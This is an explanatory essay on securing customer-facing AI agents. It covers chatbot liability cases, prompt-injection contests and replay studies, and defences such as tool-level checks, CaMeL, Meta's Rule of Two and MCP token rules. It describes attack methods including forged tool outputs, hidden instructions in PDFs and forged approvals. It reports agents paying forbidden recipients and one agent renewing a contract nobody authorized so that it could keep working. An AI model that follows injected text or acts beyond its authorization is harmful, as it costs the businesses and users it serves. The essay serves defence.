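Air Canada lost a small-claims case over its chatbot's answer to a customer who had not tried to manipulate it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if he had already travelled. A linked page on the same website said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

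Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the week and sent a death certificate. The airline refused the reduction. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them.

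The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. He reasonably relied on it.
5. He lost money as a result.

Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Based on the fares and taxes he lists, the damages should have been $20 higher, because he made two ten-dollar arithmetic errors.

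The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step, since earlier law had concerned tools that followed a fixed program. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not examine what a company must do to keep a language model accurate. His main point, that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another, does not depend on the technology.

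### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a visitor a new Tahoe SUV for $1, but he did not get the car. He had first instructed the chatbot how to answer, so this was direct prompt injection.

The reasoning in *Moffatt* would not have helped the buyer, because he could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on an offer he had engineered himself, at a tiny fraction of the car's value. Contract law would probably lead to the same result, because courts generally do not let a buyer enforce an offer when he knows the seller cannot have meant it.

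Most customers who press an agent for a concession fall between these two men. The table applies the tribunal's test to the kettle shop.

| What happens | What the customer knows | Does the reasoning in Moffatt help her? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly says that refunds last 60 days, and she buys a kettle because of it | Nothing that suggests a mistake | Yes, if she loses money as a result |
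| She truthfully says she was in hospital, and the assistant promises a refund if she posts the kettle back | She asked for an exception and received one | Probably, because shops do make such exceptions |
| She invents the hospital stay and receives the same promise | The story is false | Hardly, because she caused the mistake |
| She gets the assistant to offer a new kettle for $1 | No shop would mean it | No |

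The truthful customer in the second row is the hardest for the shop to refuse. The shop could argue that she knew about the 30-day limit, but she was asking for an exception, and a reasonable customer may assume that whoever answers for the shop can grant one. The shop's position is even weaker if its assistant has granted such exceptions before.

These disputes are about promises the company has not kept, whereas an agent with a refund tool pays at once and the company has to recover the money. Moffatt waited 15 months from his first request to the decision. If Air Canada's chatbot could have paid refunds, he would have had the money immediately and the airline would have had to pursue him. A shop may have a good legal claim against a customer who invented a hospital stay, but it is unlikely to sue her over $80. The Chevrolet dealer did not need to sue anyone because its chatbot had no way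 to sell the car.

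## A payment agent attacked 4,371 times, with and without a fixed check

Unlike the car dealer's chatbot, a payment agent needs a tool that can cause the loss, so its owner must rely on the model to refuse improper payments or on a fixed check to stop them. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared the two by sending the same attacks to the same models with and without a check. Among the runs that allow a comparison, 0.18% ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient without the check, and none did with it.

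Uchi Uchibeke, who designed, ran and analysed the study, founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. The company benefits from this result, but Uchibeke published the data and the scoring code, so others can recount the payments.

### The contest and the replay

The attacks came from a public contest that opened in March 2026. Players chatted with a simulated bank's agent and tried to get it to send money. The money was imaginary, but the contest offered real prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for beating the three hardest levels. After Uchibeke removed empty messages and a few that contained personal information, 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions remained, nearly all from the first week.

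The five levels differed in what the agent was allowed to pay.

| Level | Payments the policy allows | Attacks | Runs without the check in which the model requested a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To anyone, up to $50,000 | 709 | 10.9% |
| 2 | To three approved recipients, up to $2,500 | 938 | 3.0% |
| 3 | To one approved recipient, up to $500 | 578 | 0.1% |
| 4 | To one approved recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 1,293 | 79.4% |
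| 5 | None | 853 | 25.3% |

The main results come from Levels 2 to 4 because Levels 1 and 5 are of little use for comparing the two arrangements. Level 1 has no forbidden recipients. At Level 5, the model was instructed to call the payment tool and assured that a guard would intercept the call, so it was following instructions if it tried to pay.

Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version the model received only the attacker's last message, and in the other it received the whole series. Each version ran with and without the check, for a total of 4,371 × 14 × 2 × 2 = 244,776 planned runs, of which 225,964 finished. The check follows a specification that Uchibeke (2026) had published in March. It compared every payment request with the level's policy before the payment tool ran. The prompt contained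 nothing about the check.

### Requests, payments and forbidden payments

Uchibeke counted requests, payments, and forbidden payments separately. A request is a tool call for a transfer. A payment is a request that the simulated bank carried out. The bank would not carry out a request if, for example, the account held too little money. A forbidden payment is a payment to a recipient that the level's policy did not allow.

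At Level 4, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs. Many of these requests may have been legitimate, because the prompt told the agent to make payments to the approved recipient when they came with a valid audit code. Only 25 of the 34,972 runs at that level, or 0.07%, ended in a payment to anyone else.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
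| Runs with a request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a forbidden payment | 140 | 0 |

The rate of 140 in 76,842 is 0.18%, or about one run in 549. The second column has fewer runs because three of the models did not complete the longer conversations with the check in place. Uchibeke therefore also compared 68,970 pairs of runs that had the same model, attack and version. These pairs had 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The models requested payments almost equally often, 25,362 times without the check and 25,420 with it, so the check did not work by making the models more cautious.

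### How much a zero can prove

No forbidden payment got past the check in 69,297 runs, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. Those runs came from 790 sessions. If a share *p* of sessions like these could get a forbidden payment past the check, the chance of seeing none do so in 790 sessions would be (1 − *p*)^790. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.38%, so Uchibeke can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 0.38%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of sessions, gives the same answer (3 / 790 = 0.0038).

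Dividing 3 by the number of runs would give a much lower figure, 0.004%, but the runs are not independent. Uchibeke sent the same player's messages to many models in two versions, so each session accounts for about 88 runs.

Uchibeke treats each of the 790 sessions as the work of a different participant, but some people may have run more than one. *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* reports that the live contest's 1,151 sessions came from only 459 internet addresses. If the same ratio holds for the 790 sessions, about 315 people produced them, and the upper bound rises to about 1%. This is a rough estimate, since people can share an address and one person can use several.

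The way the check works is a better reason to expect no forbidden payments than the number of attacks. At Level 2, it compares the recipient with a list of three allowed recipients. If the comparison works, it blocks everyone else whatever the model has read, so further attacks could produce a forbidden payment only if somebody found a bug or a way around the code. The experiment mainly tested whether Uchibeke had put a working comparison in the right place. That is worth testing, because Meta also intended its software to compare two addresses before resetting an Instagram password, and the comparison failed.

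At Levels 2 to 4, the check refused 187 of 25,640 payment requests, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list. Uchibeke had earlier measured a typical delay of 53 milliseconds for the check, a small part of a run that typically took at least eight seconds.

The unclaimed $5,000 prize for Level 5 is much weaker evidence. The policy there allowed no payments at all, so only a fault in the check itself could have produced a winner. The later write-up calls the level "unwinnable by design". Players complained about this on CTFtime (2026), a site that lists such contests. One also objected that the bank's transaction history, which players needed to identify the approved recipients, appeared only days after the start. Uchibeke replied that "nothing consequential" had changed and that the organisers had only added hints.

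### Two sessions and half of the failures

The 140 forbidden payments came from just 24 sessions. One session produced 67 of them, and two sessions together produced half.

Of the 140 forbidden payments, 112 came from eight sessions in which players wrote messages containing a fake result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. Seven of the 14 models mistook this text for the tool's real output at least once and paid. De Ceukelaire's refund agent had made the same kind of mistake when it accepted a customer's fake quotation as the company's approval. The fake results never got a payment past the check, which read the recipient from the tool call and ignored the conversation.

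Without those attacks, the failure rate of the models alone would have been about 0.04%. If a few more players had thought of the same trick, the rate could have been several times higher than 0.18%. The figure therefore depends heavily on who entered the contest and cannot predict the failure rate at a real bank.

The 0.18% figure may be too low because the contest counted any completed payment as a win and the check was already running while people played. A player could beat Level 4 only with a payment that the check allowed, and Uchibeke reports in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* that 87.2% of attempts at that level succeeded. Many players were therefore trying to get money to the approved recipient, so their messages are weak evidence of how easily they could have persuaded a model to pay somebody else.

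The second reason is that a replay sends the same recorded messages no matter how the model replies. In the live contest, where the agent ran on a Claude model, players won 74.6% of their attempts at Level 1. When Uchibeke replayed the Level 1 attacks without the check, the models requested a payment in only 10.9% of runs. Some of the newer models may be harder to persuade, but the players also had no chance to adapt their messages to the new replies.

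This also weakens the case for choosing a good model and leaving out the check. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments, but nobody in the contest had been trying to persuade them. No attack worked on more than five models, though an attacker who wanted money from a particular bank would target the model that bank used.

### Payments the check allowed

With the check in place, 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4 still ended in a payment, so the check didn't get its result of zero by refusing everything. However, Uchibeke did not determine whether any of these payments was legitimate, and all of them followed a message from someone trying to get money out of the bank. The replay included no honest customers, so it can't show how often the check would block a payment that a customer was entitled to make.

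The kettle shop could use a similar check that sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order. This would stop a stranger from collecting the refund on somebody else's kettle, but a customer who falsely reported a leak would still get a refund.

Banks have this problem with money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. A mule is a real customer, and each transfer may be within the limits on recipients and amounts. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as a bank's agent against a simulated caller who attempted 107 frauds. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of them safely and gpt-oss-120b 49.5%, with the other two in between. No model handled more than two of the nine money-mule cases safely.

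In one of Pai and Xian's examples, a caller wants to move money between two accounts in her own name, which is normally fine, but she has admitted earlier in the conversation that the money is somebody else's payroll. A check against a list of approved recipients would allow the transfer, because the reason to refuse it is in the conversation, not in the tool call.

The researchers gave the agents in these tests the relevant policy documents, an advantage the agents would not have at work. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the rules itself among 698 documents, its score fell to 51.0%. The scores are preliminary. Each model tried each task once, another language model did all the grading, and none of the four is among today's strongest.

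### Scoring an airline's agent

Code can easily score a rule about recipients, because a recipient is either on the list or not. Uchibeke also had two language models read the transcripts and look for forbidden payments. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the forbidden payments that the code had confirmed, but Mistral Medium 3.5 found only 64.4%, so a study that relied on Mistral would have missed more than a third. Uchibeke also planned to have people check about 300 of the runs, but did not finish this.

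Rules about flights and returns are harder to score. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives an agent a written policy and tools for changing an airline's or a shop's database, while a language model plays the customer. Code then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. *FinVault* (2026) similarly judges attacks on financial agents by their effect on the records, in 31 scenarios drawn from regulatory cases.

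This method doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it can miss a broken rule. If the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return and the agent skips that step, the database will look the same as if she had confirmed.

Models still did poorly on the test in 2025. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on 50 airline tasks and GPT-5 scored 30%. However, these scores measure competence, and the simulated customers were not trying to cheat. An agent can fail a task by entering the wrong flight number or by granting a cancellation that the policy forbids.

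In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues turned the same tasks into a security test called τ-break. They ran an agent without the policy and looked for actions that an agent following the policy would not have taken. This produced 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent did that specific thing. They also created 30 shop tasks by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before taking sensitive actions.

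A simulated customer with no particular strategy got what she wanted from GPT-4o in 42.5% of the airline attempts. When the researchers gave the attacker the airline's policy and a plan for getting around it, the rate rose to 70.0%. In many of the successful attacks, the agent accepted a false claim without checking it, for instance that the customer had bought insurance.

The shop's authentication rule held up much better, with the planned attack succeeding against GPT-4o in 2.5% of attempts. The researchers fairly presented this as a failure to enforce even a simple rule, but the contrast with the airline is more useful because it shows that an agent can apply a rule more reliably when it has a tool that can check whether the rule is met than when it has to judge a customer's story.

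Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-4o as shop agents. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of conversations when the simulated customer had prepared tactics, and in 12% when it had the same goals but no prepared tactics. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 36% and 22%. A failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so a low one may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard.

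In the same shop, code that checked each tool call prevented only about a fifth of the failures, whereas Uchibeke's check stopped every forbidden payment. The payment request contained all the information Uchibeke's check needed, but some of the shop's rules depended on what the customer had said.

### Earlier contests and the number of tries

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had run a much larger contest a year before Uchibeke's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attacks by almost 2,000 people, who competed for $171,800 in March and April 2025. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, with tools, memory and a policy to follow. AI systems judged the attacks first, and experts from the institute decided disputed cases.

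More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model violated every policy that the contestants targeted. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. Uchibeke's players could only talk to the agent, so the APort results do not cover indirect attacks, which were the more successful kind in this contest.

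A follow-up contest allowed only indirect attacks and had a stricter standard for success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

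The 27.1% is a share of sessions, each of which could contain several attempts, whereas the later rates are shares of single attempts. These figures therefore don't show that agents had become many times safer since the first contest. Unlike a real outsider, the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. As in Uchibeke's contest, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

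When anyone can approach an agent repeatedly, the chance that at least one attack will work matters more than the success rate of a single attempt. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark got past the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within a hundred would have been 99%. Some situations evidently resist attack much better than others, so an owner can't calculate the long-run risk from the rate for one attempt.

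Those models are about a year old. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the indirect contest between the first quarter of 2026 and August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, the same pattern as in 2025.

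In June, Willison (2026) discussed a challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. Willison agreed that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which a successful one could cause irreversible damage. Dividing 3 by 6,000 gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but this holds only if the attempts are independent and the attackers have similar skill. That assumption can be wrong. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code succeeded after 720 attempts by other testers had failed.

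## Designs that keep the decision outside the model

An attack may eventually succeed against even a well-trained model, so engineers have proposed applications that stay safe when that happens. The simplest design puts the checks in the tool. More ambitious designs control which text can influence a tool call, but they make the agent less useful.

### Authorization at the tool

When the kettle shop issues a refund, it is safer for the model to supply only the order number and for ordinary code to take the customer, amount and card from records that the conversation can't change. If the model filled in all four details, each would depend on the text in its context, some of which outsiders wrote.

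| Detail | Where the code gets it | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The login session, which the code compares with the order's owner | A refund on a neighbour's order |
| Amount | The price paid, minus any earlier refunds | An $800 refund on an $80 kettle, or a second $80 |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | A payment to a stranger |
| Date | The purchase record and the server's clock | A refund on day 45 |
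| Exception | A record that only staff can write to | A promise that the customer invented |

The code has to check for earlier refunds and record the new one in a single step. Otherwise, if two tool calls arrive together, the code could find no earlier refund for either one, and the shop would pay $160.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, with payment systems enforcing their own thresholds. A check of this kind stopped every forbidden payment in Uchibeke's replay. The check takes almost no time to run, but developers have to write one for each tool that can do harm, and the customer who was in hospital has to wait for a member of staff.

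With these checks, an instruction injected into the courier's note can achieve only what the customer could have done herself, which is to get her own kettle refunded to her own card. The limit works well here because a shop customer has few permissions. It is much weaker for Ben, the manager whose assistant requested the salary file after reading meeting notes, because he is allowed to open that file. To refuse the call, the application would have to trace the request to the notes rather than to Ben.

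### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where each value came from. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. One plans and can use tools but never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains what CaMeL adds to this proposal.

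Suppose Ben asks for a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes, to be emailed to Ana. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives Ben's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them under a name, and the planning model never sees them.
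3. The reading model summarises the notes. The interpreter stores the summary under another name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before the email tool runs, a fixed check looks at the recipient, the text and their labels. If Ana may not read the notes, the interpreter refuses to send the summary.

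An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a request for the salary file, because the program was complete before the notes were opened. It can still corrupt the summary. It could also redirect the email if Ben had asked to send the summary to "whoever chaired the meeting", since the reading model would then have to find the address in the notes. The program would run as planned but email the summary to an outsider. Only the labels would stop this, by showing that the outsider may not read the notes.

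*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically that, in designs of this type, changing data labelled as untrusted can't alter any value that the program tests as trusted. However, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels which follow only the data are not enough for every plan. Suppose Ben's program sends a supplier one of two standard messages, depending on whether the notes mention a budget cut. Neither message contains text from the notes, so neither carries their labels, but the supplier can work out from the message it receives whether the notes mention a cut. To prevent this, the labels also have to cover choices that the program bases on private data.

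### Results with and without CaMeL

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure on this benchmark than marking outside text or restricting the available tools, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. They then extended the benchmark to teams of agents, where a coordinator passes parts of each task to specialists. They tested five models against 949 attacks each in each arrangement.

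| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about labels, so these figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Those rules might have prevented further harm, such as a corrupted summary going to the wrong person.

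The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all exploited the handover between agents. A coordinator would fetch outside text and send it in a message to a specialist. The specialist treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model read the outsider's words as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of data that the receiving planner can't see. Anyone who connects two separately secured agents could make the original mistake, because each agent is safe by itself.

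CaMeL also made agents worse at ordinary work. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models. The planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so developers must describe in advance what each tool's output will look like. If the notes refer to a spreadsheet that Ben didn't mention, the planner writes the program without that information.

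CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot enforce some rules. For example, the shop might require that every customer who returns a kettle eventually gets a refund. No single call breaks this rule, because the violation is a refund that never happens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it runs, looking for any path that would break such a rule. If they find one, they give it to the planner, which tries again. Their method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

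CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the planner reads nothing written by outsiders. *PACE* (2026) covers applications where this assumption fails because the planner also reads descriptions written by an attacker. This could happen to an assistant that picks up new tools through MCP if a stranger wrote one of the tool descriptions.

CaMeL also trusts the user. That is sensible for Ben, but the shop assistant's user is the customer. If she asks for a refund on day 45 with a story about a hospital, CaMeL treats her message as the trusted request, and the planner may write an orderly program that refunds the kettle. CaMeL would need a rule about dates, just as the simple refund tool does.

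### Simpler patterns and what they give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* places CaMeL among the more demanding of a range of designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they prefer agents restricted to a limited set of tasks. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to do this.

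| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Handle requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the plan after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Use details that don't fit the restricted answer |
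| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads outside text | Let the tool-using model see what the text contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | React to anything the program left out |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Fit the answer to the way she asked |

Map-reduce limits the harm a malicious file can do by restricting what a model can report about it. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included, which its author could also have done by sending a fake invoice, but they can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

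Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider two patterns for a shop's support assistant, the action selector and context minimisation. An action selector could respond to the kettle's buyer by opening the returns page for her latest order, where she would fill in the form herself. This is very safe and may be all that many customers need. However, the model does little more than a good menu would, and a customer with an unusual problem gets no help. The researchers rely on authentication to stop one customer from returning another's order, so their patterns supplement the checks in the refund tool.

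### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can use a cruder test before choosing any of these patterns. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developers need "another reliable means of validation".

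Meta, which based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, gives an example of each permitted pair:

- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the customer's private details, so she has to confirm each booking or payment.
- A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms on any site, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins.
- A programming agent can change internal systems, so a filter admits only data from known authors.

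Each agent loses a different ability. The travel assistant can't book a cheap room while its user is asleep, the research assistant can't use its user's subscriptions, and the programming agent can't look up an answer on a public forum. The filter also needs a reliable way to tell who wrote something, and De Ceukelaire's forged emails show how hard that can be.

The kettle shop's assistant has all three properties. Approving 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each would take staff 33 hours, so the shop would save little by using an agent. The refund tool's checks could reasonably count as the other means of validation, though Meta does not define how reliable that validation must be.

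Meta's own account-recovery tool also had all three properties. It read messages from strangers, had power over private accounts and could send password resets. Its validation step compared email addresses, and it failed. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, so it would have done little to help the owner of Lobstar Wilde, the bot that gave away all its tokens.

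### Tokens in MCP

All of these designs depend on identifying whose rights an agent is using, and in many applications an access token carries that information. Suppose Ana's assistant connects to a document server through MCP, and the document server fetches its files from a separate storage service. The assistant presents a token that allows it to use the document server on Ana's behalf. The document server could easily pass the same token to the storage service.

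Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July version, requires a server to reject any token that was not issued specifically for it and forbids the server from passing on the token it received. A document server that calls a storage service needs a separate token from the storage service's own issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives the reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can enter the others. The storage service's logs may also show the wrong party as the source of a request, and the client can bypass limits that the document server was supposed to apply.

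The same document requires servers to take the user's identity from her token, never from what the client supplies. The refund tool follows this rule. A server that connects many clients to another company's service must also ask for the user's consent to each client separately. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions the client requests and show where the tokens will be sent.

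These rules apply only where developers use them. The November 2025 version made authorization optional for Model Context Protocol implementations. The July 2026 version tightened several details, such as requiring a client to check which issuer answered its request if the response names one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept.

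Valid tokens do not stop an agent from taking actions that nobody asked for. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale imagines a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and reset the password, even though every token is valid. *CONTINUITY* (2026) makes the related point that permissions can establish who may act without determining where the result goes.

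Kale proposes that ordinary code record the operation the user requested and attach a signed copy to every tool call, so that a tool can refuse any other operation. This would work well for the PDF, because a request for a summary doesn't include a password reset. It would work less well for a request like "sort out my account", because something has to translate that into a list of operations. If a model does the translation, the signature proves only that the model chose those operations.

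### Guidance from NIST and OpenAI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet settled these matters. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked for information about securing agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

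In February another part of NIST proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would cover how a person delegates authority to an agent, how to log the agent's actions and how to track the sources of its data. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are hard to predict, which is also the main difficulty with tokens limited to one task. They wanted to start with agents that companies use internally and possibly cover public-facing ones, like the shop's, later.

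*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE now has a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still collecting more. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the original paper used "AI". In a separate post, NIST warns developers not to return to outdated security practices in their hurry and urges them to build on existing identity standards.

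OpenAI's guide recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task and one service, with a separate authorization decision at the system the action affects. It also recommends that companies work out the most serious action an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision. For the shop's assistant, replacing the old service account with the new refund tool reduces that action from refunding every order in the shop to issuing one refund within the rules.

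### Approval by a person

A person asked to approve an action needs to know exactly what will happen. According to OpenAI, reviewers should see the proposed effect, the resource it changes and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a refund, the approval screen should show the order, the amount, the card and the reason the case needs approval. Ordinary code should build that screen from the tool call, because the agent's summary may repeat whatever misled the agent.

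The approval must also reach the payment system by a route that the requester can't use. Otherwise the requester can supply the approval himself, as De Ceukelaire did with his fake quotation and Costello did when he impersonated an administrator. In a safer arrangement, a staff member logs in to a separate page and approves one refund. The page stores her name, the order, the amount and an expiry time, and the payment system issues only the refund in that record, and only once. If the agent later changes the amount, it needs a new approval.

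Even a good approval screen depends on the person reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that careful ones could miss data hidden in invisible characters. A company should therefore ask for approval rarely and let fixed checks handle routine cases.

### How much can trained models do?

People who work on agents disagree about how far to rely on the model itself. David C of the NCSC, Willison, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that some injections will always succeed, so they want designs that limit the damage. Others expect training, filters and monitoring to provide more of the protection. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the security weblog mbgsec complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said injection could be fixed. However, a December 2025 CyberScoop headline, cited in FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security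 Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), reported OpenAI as saying that the problem may never be "solved" for browser agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence for both sides. For GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% without any change to the model, and closing the gap between agents stopped the remaining attacks. A company that has to use a weak model is unlikely to get such a result from a better prompt. But without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. CaMeL had almost nothing left to prevent for these two models, and it still made them worse at ordinary tasks.

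Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks a week, and one of them contains an attack. If 1.5% of attacks succeed, one gets through about every 67 weeks. If CaMeL lowers the success rate on ordinary tasks by 13.4 points, 134 more tasks fail every week. CaMeL isn't worth using when the worst outcome is an $80 refund, but it probably is when the agent can empty the company's bank account.

The calculation assumes that attackers won't change their methods. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since people who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model in large tests. Claude Code's auto mode also had a perfect score before Rehberger attacked it. With a fixed plan, an attacker's instruction can't add a tool call, however it is worded.

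There is also good evidence for monitoring. In Anthropic's study of approvals, Claude Code's auto mode did far better than the human testers, so a trained filter can review actions better than a person who has stopped paying attention. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually take over the approvals its rule requires. OpenAI also sees a use for models that review an agent's actions and recommend when to involve a person, but insists in its guide that their advice must never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

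The disagreement matters less for authorization at the tool, which takes little effort and doesn't interfere with permitted work, so a company should have it whichever model the company uses. CaMeL and similar designs are harder to justify for an agent that runs on a strong model and can only do things that are easy to undo. They make most sense where an agent reads text from strangers on behalf of someone with extensive rights, and where a single successful attack would do great damage.

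### Rules that nobody wrote

Even a working check enforces only the rule that someone wrote. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, which nobody authorized the agent to sign.

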